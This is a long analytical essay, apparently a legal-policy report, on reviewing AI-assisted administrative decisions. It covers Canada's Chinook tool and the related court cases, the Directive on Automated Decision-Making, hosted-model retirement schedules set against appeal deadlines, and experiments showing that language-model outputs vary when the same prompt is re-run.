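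IRCC maintains that Chinook uses no AI or advanced analytics for decision-making, contains no decision-making algorithm and recommends no result. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, accept that description and suggest calling Chinook a decision support tool. IRCC does have automated analytics systems, but told the committee that they operate independently of Chinook. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines an algorithmic system for sorting visa applications, which is also separate from Chinook.

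A spreadsheet can still affect a decision, because an officer who reads a row of personal details and picks a stock reason may never open the applicant's eight-page study plan.

### What the department kept

Chinook became public knowledge through two court cases. Andie Daponte, an IRCC director who had helped create it, swore affidavits in at least two cases, *Zahra* in about April 2021 and *Ocran* in about July, according to an access request published as the Investigative Journalism Foundation's *A-2021-70080* (2022). Abigail Ocran was challenging the refusal of a study permit. On judicial review, the department must send the court a certified tribunal record, roughly the Canadian counterpart of the American administrative record. Chinook spreadsheets were missing from the record, and IRCC had not kept them. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision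 Making* reports that the government used an affidavit to address whether their absence made the record deficient.

Lawyers told The Logic that officers using Chinook deleted their working notes, so nobody could use the notes as evidence in a challenge. In February 2022 Jenny Kwan, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether IRCC retained or deleted "working notes related to individual factual assessments" (openparliament.ca, 2022). In testimony on openparliament.ca, an IRCC official said that the determination, decision notes, ground for refusal and refusal letter all went into GCMS, whether an officer worked in Chinook, in GCMS or on paper. The official also said that the department did not delete any officer's determination or rationale. According to another answer on openparliament.ca, an officer might write something "on the side, like on a piece of paper", but anything pertinent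 to the decision would be in the system.

Both accounts can be true, because IRCC kept the decision and reasons the officer entered but discarded the spreadsheet she had worked in. The deletion was routine, so the spreadsheet could be gone before the applicant had any reason to ask for it.

Treating the working notes like a piece of paper leaves the officer to judge what was pertinent, even though her decision is the one under challenge. If she wrote "plan looks vague" next to an application and never opened the plan, the applicant would want to see that note. The comparison has some force, since few people would expect an official to keep every scribble, but a Chinook spreadsheet also records what the program showed her. An expert could in principle rebuild that display from the GCMS data as they stood that day, the right version of Chinook and the indicators then in use, but nobody could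 rebuild the notes.

The risk indicators are harder to assess. IRCC said in *CIMM* (2022) that any indicator or keyword on an application would appear in the GCMS notes, and that "N/A" would appear if there was none. If officers always did this, the deletion harmed applicants less than their lawyers feared. But IRCC also refused to release specific keywords connected to investigative techniques and risk profiles, saying that this could encourage fraud, and it kept no global statistics on how often officers used them. An applicant might therefore learn that her file had an indicator, but not how the department treated other people with the same one.

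### The Federal Court's answer

Canadian judges usually review a visa refusal for reasonableness. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling in *Vavilov* (2019), the refusal must be justified, transparent and intelligible. The judge looks at the officer's reasons and the record behind them, much as an American court does under *State Farm*. The judge may separately ask whether the process was fair.

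In *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), the Federal Court could have decided whether a record without the Chinook spreadsheets was complete. It dismissed the case on other grounds and, as CILA notes, left that question undecided.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant argued that Chinook was artificial intelligence made by Microsoft and that the refusal rested on it. Justice Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision, and added that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. His reasoning would cover a decision made with real AI, but IRCC described Chinook as an Excel tool that drew no conclusions, and the case did not test what happens when software writes its own assessment. The law firm Fasken's headline, *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023), therefore overstates the ruling, and BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write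 Legal Decisions* overstates it further.

Later applicants tried to show that Chinook had made the process unfair. In *Raja v. Canada* (2023), the applicant argued that the tool let officers extract information and produce notes faster than a traditional review would. Justice Ahmed rejected the argument because the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss a key consideration. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes a later ruling to the same effect. That applicant pointed out that she and her family members had received similar reasons, but the judge thought different reasons would have been more worrying, since the family had filed the same documents. The judge also found that her account of how Chinook worked was speculation rather than "clear evidence".

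Applicants need evidence of what Chinook did in their own cases, but the spreadsheet that might supply it no longer exists. New York's highest court had some sympathy with a similar complaint about FST, but the Federal Court has been less receptive. One likely reason is that a visa applicant can also win by comparing the officer's reasons with the application.

Three applicants won that way. In *Safarian v. Canada* (2023), the officer's notes on a study permit consisted largely of stock wording that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond did not regard stock wording as improper in itself, but he had to be satisfied that the officer had considered the facts, and he had to be able to follow her reasoning. He found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi v. Canada* (2023), he found that the officer had not properly considered the applicant's detailed explanation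 of her study plan and change of career. The officer had used Chinook 3+. Grammond did not find that it had caused the mistake, but he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. A program that sends a model only the first 150 pages of Joan Pruitt's file has the same defect.

*Mehrara* came closest to deciding whether the missing material mattered. The case concerned a study permit and a related visitor visa. The applicants offered an affidavit by William Tao as expert evidence on how Chinook worked, which the government asked the court to strike out in full. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had doubted the logic of the study plan without addressing detailed evidence about the applicant's education, work and business plans. He did not find that Chinook had taken over the officer's judgment, or that using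 it was unfair. He did not need the material Chinook had generated, because the mismatch between the evidence and the reasons was already plain.

On those facts, the court accepted the government's position that the saved notes and letter were enough. But Battista also cautioned that systematically deleting what a processing tool generates may not be best practice, particularly where there are risk indicators. The caution is justified, because an officer could refuse a student mainly because of a risk indicator, leave it out of her notes, and give a plausible reason about the student's finances. Her reasons would match the file, so a judge comparing the two would find nothing wrong. Only the deleted material could show the indicator's role. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reads *Mehrara* as entitling an applicant to know "not much at all" about the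 technology behind a decision.

The law seems to have changed little since. Karas and Asadi, writing in July 2026, discuss no Chinook ruling later than *Mehrara* and conclude that an applicant must connect the tool to a specific error. A 2026 ruling that did not concern Chinook, reported by Canadian Lawyer, is slightly more favourable to applicants. The court noted that the government may have to disclose more documents when someone alleges bias or an unfair process, although the duty remains narrower than in an ordinary civil lawsuit. If judges apply the same approach to visa cases, a well-drafted allegation of unfairness could lead to the disclosure of prompts and drafts that a department has saved, but not of a spreadsheet it has deleted.

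### Which systems the directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets more demanding standards than these rulings. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that manages government administration, and its directives bind federal departments but not private companies. It amended this directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, but the wording quoted here is from the 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, shows the changes officials proposed, which may differ from those they adopted. The duty to have experts review a system was clause 6.3.5 in 2023 and 6.3.6 in the draft, while the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* cites it as 6.3.7. A department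 or litigant relying on a particular clause has to check the amended text.

The directive applies to automated decision systems whether or not they use AI. It defines such a system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including simple rules-based systems. The system must help make an administrative decision or a "related assessment about a client". An administrative decision is one that an authorized official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests.

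Under that wording, a language model that drafts benefit refusals is covered even if an official signs every letter. A tool that only picks out facts is a harder case. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the federal government's AI register, found that a large share of the registered systems provide informational support, such as summaries. One AI system highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing applications to hire temporary foreign workers. This clearly assists the officers' judgment, but a department could argue that highlighting is not an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* refers to systems that "fully or partially automate" a decision, which leaves some room for that argument.

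Chinook might fall within the definition too, since it offers officers reasons for refusal. In a briefing dated February 2024, IRCC told the immigration committee that it was putting Chinook through an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the risk questionnaire that the directive requires. The briefing still gave fall 2023 as the expected completion date.

The directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020, and it excludes systems in a test environment. It does not cover agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. Agencies and state-owned corporations can agree to adopt it.

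For each system within its scope, the department must publish an impact assessment before the system goes into use and update it when the system's functions change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it. The answers place the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Expected effects of the decisions | Must a person make the final decision? | Who approves the system |
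|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | No | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | No | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse and continuing | Yes | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | Yes | Treasury Board |

### The duties to explain, document and keep

Clause 6.2.3 requires a meaningful explanation of "how and why the decision was made", and the impact level determines its form. At level I, the department may publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must give the client an explanation whenever it denies a benefit or service. A department can write that explanation without the model only if it knows what the model contributed. If it kept neither the prompt nor the output, it will struggle to explain how the letter was drafted, even if it can explain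 why the official signed it.

Clause 6.2.8 requires departments to document "the decisions of automated decision systems", following the government's general rules on information. Clause 6.3.4 adds that data the system uses and generates must be traceable, and that the department must retain and dispose of them lawfully. These clauses are good grounds for saving the prompt, the retrieved material and the unedited draft, though neither lists these records or sets a retention period. They also allow lawful disposal, so they would not by themselves rule out deleting a draft after a fixed time.

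The 2024 draft would have extended the documentation requirement to "decisions and assessments". Including assessments matters for a language model because a department can say that the official made the decision and the model merely assessed the file. The draft would also have required departments to record when a person overrode the system, which could later help a judge see whether officials ever disagreed with it.

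Clause 6.2.5 contains the rules on keeping software. If a department uses a proprietary license, it must ensure three things:

- the department receives and safeguards all released versions of the proprietary components;
- the government keeps the right to access and test the system, including all those versions, when an audit, investigation or judicial proceeding makes it necessary, with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure; and
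- the government can authorize outsiders to review and audit the components.

Unlike the duty to explain, these duties are the same at every impact level, from I to IV. Soon after the directive took effect, *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), by the law firm Osler, advised software suppliers that they would have to deliver a copy of their products and allow testing. The department has to include both requirements in its contract, because the directive gives it no power over a vendor that refuses.

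The clause would have solved much of the trouble in the earlier disputes. A Canadian department in Houston's position would have held its own copy of the scoring software and could have let the teachers' expert test it. The version of FST from before the 2011 rewrite would still have been available to a defendant whose case depended on it.

### A model the department never receives

Suppose a Canadian department uses a program like the one in Pruitt's case, which a contractor built on a hosted model. The contractor can hand over its code and system prompts, but not the model's weights, because the vendor gives it only the model's answers.

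| Words in the 2023 text | The contractor's program | The vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| "All released versions" | The department can keep each one | It can record the names of the snapshots it used, but a list of names is not a set of versions |
| "delivered to" the department | Yes, if the contract requires it | No |
| "safeguarded by" the department | Yes | No, because the vendor controls every copy |
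| "right to access and test" | Yes | Yes while the snapshot runs; after retirement, only if the vendor has agreed to keep it and make it available |
| "authorize external parties" to review | Yes | Only if the vendor's terms allow it |

The department can avoid a breach of the delivery duty only if the model is not a "proprietary software component". It could argue that the model is not one, because nobody wrote the weights as code and because clause 6.3.1 refers separately to a system's "underlying model", a term the drafters did not use in the version clause. It could also argue that it has bought a service and that the vendor has released no software to anyone.

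The contrary reading is stronger. The definition of an automated decision system includes deep learning and neural nets, so the drafters knew that the important part of a system might be a trained model. Without the model, the contractor's code would only send requests to a service that is no longer available, which would be of little use in the audits and court cases for which the government reserved its right to test. The access right also covers "automated decision systems" as a whole, including proprietary components, so it covers the model even if the delivery duty does not.

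A contract can satisfy the access right on paper by letting the government test any snapshot it has used, but no test is possible once the vendor has deleted the weights. To meet the clause in practice, a department would need the vendor to promise archival access for at least as long as an appeal could take. The directive also requires continuity planning at the higher impact levels, but a department could meet that requirement by planning to switch to another model. The 2024 draft dropped the continuity requirement as a separate clause.

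The draft's new clause on software versions would not have solved the problem. It called for "obtaining and safeguarding all released versions of software components" under any license, including open-source ones. The draft dropped the word "delivered", but it is hard to see how a department could obtain and safeguard a model that it can only query over the internet. A department could comply more easily by choosing a model whose weights it can download, and clause 6.2.4 already requires departments to consider open-source software when they choose a license.

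No official guidance or published impact assessment appears to settle whether a department may use a hosted model that the vendor will not hand over. The scope guide explains which systems the directive covers, and the peer review guide explains how experts should examine a system before launch. Osler's advice to suppliers dates from 2019, when the typical product was software that a vendor could copy and deliver.

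Even a clear breach might not win an appeal. Under clause 7, the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that does not comply, and the right to test the software belongs to the government, not to the person refused a benefit. She could cite the breach as a sign that the process was unfair, but she would still have to connect the missing model to a fault in the decision about her. After *Raja* and *Mehrara*, she would do better to start with the letter and the file.

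## How hosted models are retired, and how long appeals take

Canada's right to test software for a court case is of little use if the vendor withdraws the model before the case reaches a judge. Vendors publish retirement dates, so an agency can compare them with the time an appeal may take. Recent models have mostly lasted one to two and a half years after release. A dispute over a disability benefit can take longer than that to reach a federal judge, and people often have six years to sue a US agency.

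### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the standard model in ChatGPT. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The company had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, around the release of GPT-5, and brought it back after some paying users asked for more time. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3, but only inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

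The January announcement did not change the API (application programming interface), which other companies' programs use to send requests to a model. A program like the one that drafted Joan Pruitt's letter uses an API, so it would have kept working as before on February 14.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists different API removal dates for different versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", which followed the model in the ChatGPT app, on February 17, 2026. It set October 23 as the last day for the original May 2024 snapshot. The August and November 2024 snapshots are due to be removed on January 14, 2027. An agency that recorded only "GPT-4o" in its file would not know which date applied.

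People who had typed their questions into ChatGPT, as officials did for the terminated humanities grants, lost access to the model soonest. Four days after the app dropped GPT-4o, the API dropped the closest equivalent to the app's version. The dated snapshots that remained were similar but not the same, so their answers would be weaker evidence of what the app had produced.

beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale*, a short article on a legal research site, presents GPT-4o's retirement as a warning to courts that any AI tool they build depends on a model they do not control. Its examples include a kiosk that helps people without lawyers and an assistant that drafts memos for judges. It advises courts to know which model they are using and when it changes, to test the tool regularly on real court questions, and to be able to switch it off quickly.

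The advice is sound, but the example supports it less than it seems to. A kiosk that used GPT-4o through the API kept working after February 13. The article also warns that a model can change "without notice", but OpenAI gave a little notice here. Saved results from a court's regular tests may also help on appeal.

### What "retired" can mean

People use "retired" for several events that affect an appeal differently. A model removed from a chat app, as happened in ChatGPT in February 2026, may still be available through the API. It may answer differently there because the app adds its own system prompt and settings.

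When a model is removed from the API, the programs that agencies and contractors have built on it stop working. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model return an error. The model may still run somewhere, though. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many companies' models through Bedrock. Once Bedrock has dropped a model, AWS's *Model lifecycle* allows for a private arrangement between a customer and the model's developer. Either option would provide archival access, but neither company guarantees it.

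Moving an alias to a new snapshot produces no error, so it is the easiest change to miss. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI shut down its August 2025 snapshot, and which model it would then point to. In August 2026, OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns named only the dated snapshot. By November it also named the alias, so both were due to stop on December 11. If the alias had survived, a program using it could have kept drafting letters with a different model.

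A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" includes a date, and "claude-opus-4-5" was an undated name for the same model. Newer names, such as "claude-opus-4-8", have no date. An agency that finds an undated name in its logs should ask the vendor whether the name always referred to the same snapshot.

Deleting a model's weights is irreversible, but a vendor can retire a model without deleting them. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which it could hardly do if it always deleted the weights at retirement.

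Vendors also shut down services connected to a model, and these may hold text that an agency could easily have kept. OpenAI let developers store reusable prompts on its platform, but announced in June 2026 that the feature would close on November 30. Its Evals service, which developers used to test models, was due to close the same day. An agency that had left its system prompt in one and its test results in the other would have needed to copy both before then, even if the model would stay available for years.

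At different times OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for the same GPT-5 snapshot, so two experts following its advice a few months apart could have made their substitute runs on different models. Anthropic's newer models reject some sampling settings that older ones accepted, such as temperature, so someone may have to alter a saved request before a newer model will accept it.

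### Who can use preserved weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. From that date, the promise also covered models in significant internal use. Anthropic said this would let it make past models available again. Its reasons included the needs of researchers and of users attached to a particular model, and the possible interests of the models themselves, but it did not mention courts or appeals.

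Anthropic has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat app and, by request, through the API. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intended to grant requests liberally, and it invited anyone who would find the model valuable to apply. An agency that had used Opus 3, or an expert hired by someone challenging its decision, could therefore ask for access. But Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models, and by December 2026 it still described wider public access to past models only as a hope.

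The 2025 commitment therefore gives neither a court nor a former customer any right to use a retired model, but it does mean the model should still exist if a judge decides that someone needs to test it. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Running a few hundred test requests for one lawsuit should cost much less, which weakens any objection based on expense. It is unclear, however, whether a judge would order a company outside the case to run them.

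The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, and it covers the weights but does not mention the software that ran them. A model restored years later on new software might behave slightly differently. OpenAI's published deprecation policy contains no comparable promise to keep weights.

### Published schedules and actual dates

Retirement schedules depend on both who made the model and where an agency buys access. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and sets its own retirement dates for them, with a separate schedule for Azure Government. AWS has one policy for models it launched on Bedrock on or after September 7, 2026, and another, set out in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, for earlier ones. Google Cloud sets its own dates for the Claude models it manages.

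| Service | Minimum life of a model | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | None stated | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized versions, and possibly only 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic API | An earliest retirement date for each active model, typically a year after release | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
| Microsoft Azure, under its July 2025 policy | 365 days for generally available models, 90 to 120 days for previews | At least 60 days for generally available models |
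| Bedrock, earlier models (AWS) | 12 months | At least 6 months |
| Bedrock, models launched since September 7, 2026 (AWS) | Whatever date the model's own information page gives | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model |

The minimum life runs from the model's release, or from its launch on the service. An agency that starts using a model ten months after its release may have only two months of the guaranteed year left.

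Actual lifetimes have varied more than the policies suggest. Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. OpenAI has generally kept its main models longer. The next table compares several models. Azure's dates come from the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, and dates from December 11, 2026 onward are the vendors' plans.

| Model | Released | Developer's notice | Leaves the developer's API | Time since release | Date on another service |
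|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | May 2024 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 29 months | Azure: October 1, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | Azure: October 14, 2026 |
| GPT-5, first snapshot | August 2025 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | February 19, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months | Bedrock, US regions: September 10, 2026 |
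| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 13 months | Bedrock: October 14, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | Bedrock: January 8, 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | Bedrock: April 8, 2027 |

The same model can therefore be retired at different times on different services. The Claude models in the table last four or five months longer on Bedrock than on Anthropic's own API, while Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 three months before OpenAI did. If an agency can no longer run a snapshot on its usual service, it should check the others before telling a court that the model is unavailable. It should also record which service it used at the time of the decision, because the surrounding software may differ between services.

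Some models are retired much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025 and removed it from the API that July, less than five months later. OpenAI advises against using previews for critical work unless the customer can switch models at short notice. An agency whose decisions people can appeal has even more reason to avoid them.

### When the notice is short

Vendors do not always keep to their published notice periods. OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would remove the last GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 from its API, although it promises six months for generally available models. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but its list of model retirements gives no reason. AWS promises at least six months' warning for its earlier models, but its list shows only five weeks between warning and withdrawal for Claude 3 Haiku in several Asian regions.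 AWS gave the full six months in its US government regions.

An existing customer may also lose access to a Bedrock model before its retirement date if they go 15 days without using it after AWS announces the retirement. If an agency moves all its new cases to a newer model as soon as the announcement arrives, then within a month it might be unable to test the old model for pending appeals, even though other customers can use it for another five months. Sending the old model an occasional test request would avoid this.

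Governments can also interrupt access. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported on June 30 that Anthropic was waiting for government approval to restore full access to its most powerful models. Access to Mythos and Fable was still restricted then. Anthropic promises in its schedule not to retire Claude Fable 5 before June 9, 2027, but that date does not guarantee customers uninterrupted access.

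An order to stop using a product differs from retirement because the model can remain available to others. In 2026 the US government directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the company's models continued to run for other customers. If an agency had saved and disclosed the inputs to a decision, the challenger's expert could send them to the same snapshot from an ordinary account, even though the agency could not. An agency in that position should check whether the direction still binds it, and whether it bars a test for a court case, before telling a judge that a re-run is impossible.

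### How long a decision stays open to challenge

Under 28 U.S.C. § 2401(a), most civil suits against the United States must begin within six years after the right to sue arises. This limit covers many challenges to agency action, unless another law sets a shorter one. OpenAI set an October 2026 shutdown date for the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, giving it an unusually long life of about 40 months. Someone who waited nearly six years to sue over a decision made with that snapshot would be suing well after its shutdown.

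In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six-year period for challenging a federal agency's final action starts when the action injures the person suing. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and later challenged a 2011 rule on the fees that businesses pay when customers use debit cards. The government argued that the time had run out in 2017, before the business existed, but the Court allowed Corner Post to proceed.

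The ruling matters most for regulations, because a business founded in 2040 might be able to challenge a rule that an agency drafted with AI in 2026. It changes less for someone like Pruitt, who is harmed as soon as a decision is final. But even she has six years to file suit, and the judge may need the record many months after that.

Social Security disability claims have much shorter filing deadlines, but more stages. A claimant whose application fails usually asks the agency to reconsider it, then requests a hearing before an administrative law judge, who hears evidence and decides the claim afresh. The claimant must then go to the agency's Appeals Council before suing in federal court. Each step normally has a 60-day deadline, and the agency presumes its notice arrives five days after the date on it. A claimant who uses all the time allowed at all four steps takes 260 days, even if the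 agency answers every request immediately.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is shorter than one of these 65-day periods. It could therefore announce and complete a model's retirement before the claimant's first appeal is due.

The timeline below follows an invented claimant who receives an AI-drafted denial dated March 2, 2026, and files each appeal on the last permitted day. The agency's processing time at each stage is also invented, but the model dates come from the vendors' schedules.

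| Date | The appeal | The model that might have drafted the denial |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2026 | The agency mails the denial | All the models below are running |
| April 14, 2026 | The claimant has not yet appealed | Anthropic announces Claude Sonnet 4's retirement |
| May 6, 2026 | Last day to request reconsideration | |
| June 15, 2026 | Reconsideration is pending | Claude Sonnet 4 leaves Anthropic's API |
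| October 5, 2026 | The agency denies the claim again | |
| October 14, 2026 | The claimant has eight weeks left to request a hearing | Claude Sonnet 4 leaves Bedrock |
| December 9, 2026 | Last day to request a hearing | |
| December 11, 2026 | The claimant is waiting for a hearing | OpenAI's date for removing the first GPT-5 snapshot |
| January 14, 2027 | Still waiting | OpenAI's date for removing the last GPT-4o snapshots |
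| February 17, 2027 | Still waiting | Anthropic may retire Claude Sonnet 4.6 from this date |
| October 4, 2027 | The administrative law judge denies the claim | |
| June 5, 2028 | The Appeals Council declines to review it | |
| August 9, 2028 | Last day to sue in federal court | |

If the agency used Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic, it loses access during the first review. With GPT-5 or GPT-4o, it loses access before the hearing. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released two weeks before the denial, is not guaranteed to be available after February 2027, almost 18 months before the last day to sue.

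In this program, losing the model behind the first denial may do little harm, because the hearing leads to a new decision. If the Appeals Council declines to step in, a federal court reviews the judge's decision, so the decision file for any model the judge used in October 2027 matters more. The claimant has until August 2028 to sue, ten months after the judge's decision. If a model is guaranteed to be available for a year after release, the guarantee would cover that deadline only if the model was less than two months old when the judge used it, and the court would still need time to hear the case.

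Pruitt's program has fewer appeal stages, but her position is worse. The agency reviewed her case only on documents, so the March letter was still central when she sued. If that letter also dates from March 2026, the judge would take up her case in May 2027. If the published retirement dates hold, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 would all have been removed from their developers' APIs by then.

An agency could improve the chances that its model is still available during an appeal by always using the newest one, but it would have little time to test each model before relying on it. For decisions about people's income, good testing seems more valuable than a few extra months in which someone might re-run a case.

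The notice period is the agency's last chance to test the old snapshot without special access. The agency can resend the saved inputs from past decisions and keep the answers. It would have to include every recent decision that someone could still challenge, not only those already under appeal. In the timeline, Anthropic's notice arrives on April 14, but the claimant has until May 6 to file the first appeal.

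## Running the same prompt again: what experiments show

An agency that resends a saved prompt before the vendor retires the model may get back a different letter. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the usual way of removing that randomness does not fully work on a hosted service. If Joan Pruitt's agency had saved the exact request behind her March letter and the snapshot still ran, her expert could send the request twenty times and count the denials. The count would show how the model tends to answer, which helps with some arguments on appeal and hardly at all with others.

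### Temperature and rounding

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model calculates a score for every token it could write next. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, then repeats the process with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token i has the score sᵢ and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

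pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose that only two tokens are plausible after the words "the claimant": "can", with a score of 2, and "cannot", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software writes "can" 73 percent of the time. At 0.5, it does so 88 percent of the time. At zero the formula no longer works, so the software takes the token with the highest score. The model calculates each token from the text before it, so a single different token can change the rest of a letter.

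Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different letters, because computers round. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it can't store enough digits to keep the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A token's score is the result of many additions, so doing them in a different order can change the score slightly. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks.

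*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the changing order of additions to server load. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. A request at nine in the morning may share the server with far more traffic than the same request at midnight. The company found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which engineers often blame, plays no part when a model writes an answer. On one processor, the same multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row as long as the batch stayed the same.

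To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the affected parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After that, all 1,000 answers were identical.

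The fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on ordinary software and 42 seconds on the faster of two versions of the fix. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have adopted the approach, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang did so. An agency that runs its own open-weight model can therefore get repeatable text if it also keeps the same software and the same type of processor.

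A customer of a hosted model can't install the fix, and *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, reports that hosted services currently don't guarantee identical output. It quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at temperature zero "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls". Setting the temperature to zero can still make output more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent when the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent.

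Some models don't support a temperature of zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites Microsoft documentation that lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. According to DeepSeek's documentation, setting the temperature on its reasoning model has no effect but triggers no error. A log entry reading "temperature 0" may therefore record a setting that the contractor requested but the service never applied. Reasoning models may also vary more between runs because, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes, an early difference can grow over a long chain of steps.

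An expert should copy the original temperature, even if zero would give more consistent results. If Pruitt's program ran at a temperature of 1, it would write "cannot" in the two-token example 27 percent of the time, but a re-run at zero would never produce that word.

### Legal questions asked twenty times

A difference between runs would matter on appeal if it changed which party wins, not just the wording. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested how often the winner changes. It used 500 federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, since those cases usually raise a hard question with a good argument on each side. OpenAI's o1 model reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party. It also changed the names, because models had almost certainly been trained on the original opinions.

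The researchers then asked each of three models every question 20 times, using identical text, a temperature of zero and every other available setting chosen to reduce randomness. They asked for a clear winner in a follow-up request. They called a model unstable on a question if it picked a different party in even one of its 20 answers.

| Model | Unstable questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
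| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |
| o1, at its fixed temperature of 1 | 14 of 50 | 28% |

The models mostly gave unstable answers on different questions, and only 24 questions were unstable for all of the first three models. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had picked opposite winners and found no unsound analysis. The answers simply weighed the arguments or interests differently. This should worry Pruitt more than the percentages do, because a judge who reads one well-argued letter can't tell from it that the same request might have produced an equally well-argued letter in Pruitt's favor.

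The percentages probably overstate the problem for routine benefit reviews, because experienced judges had disagreed about every one of these cases. The definition also counts a 19-to-1 split as unstable, and GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers to many questions split close to that. But 20 runs don't detect all instability. A model that gives a minority answer 5 percent of the time will still give 20 matching answers in about 36 percent of tests.

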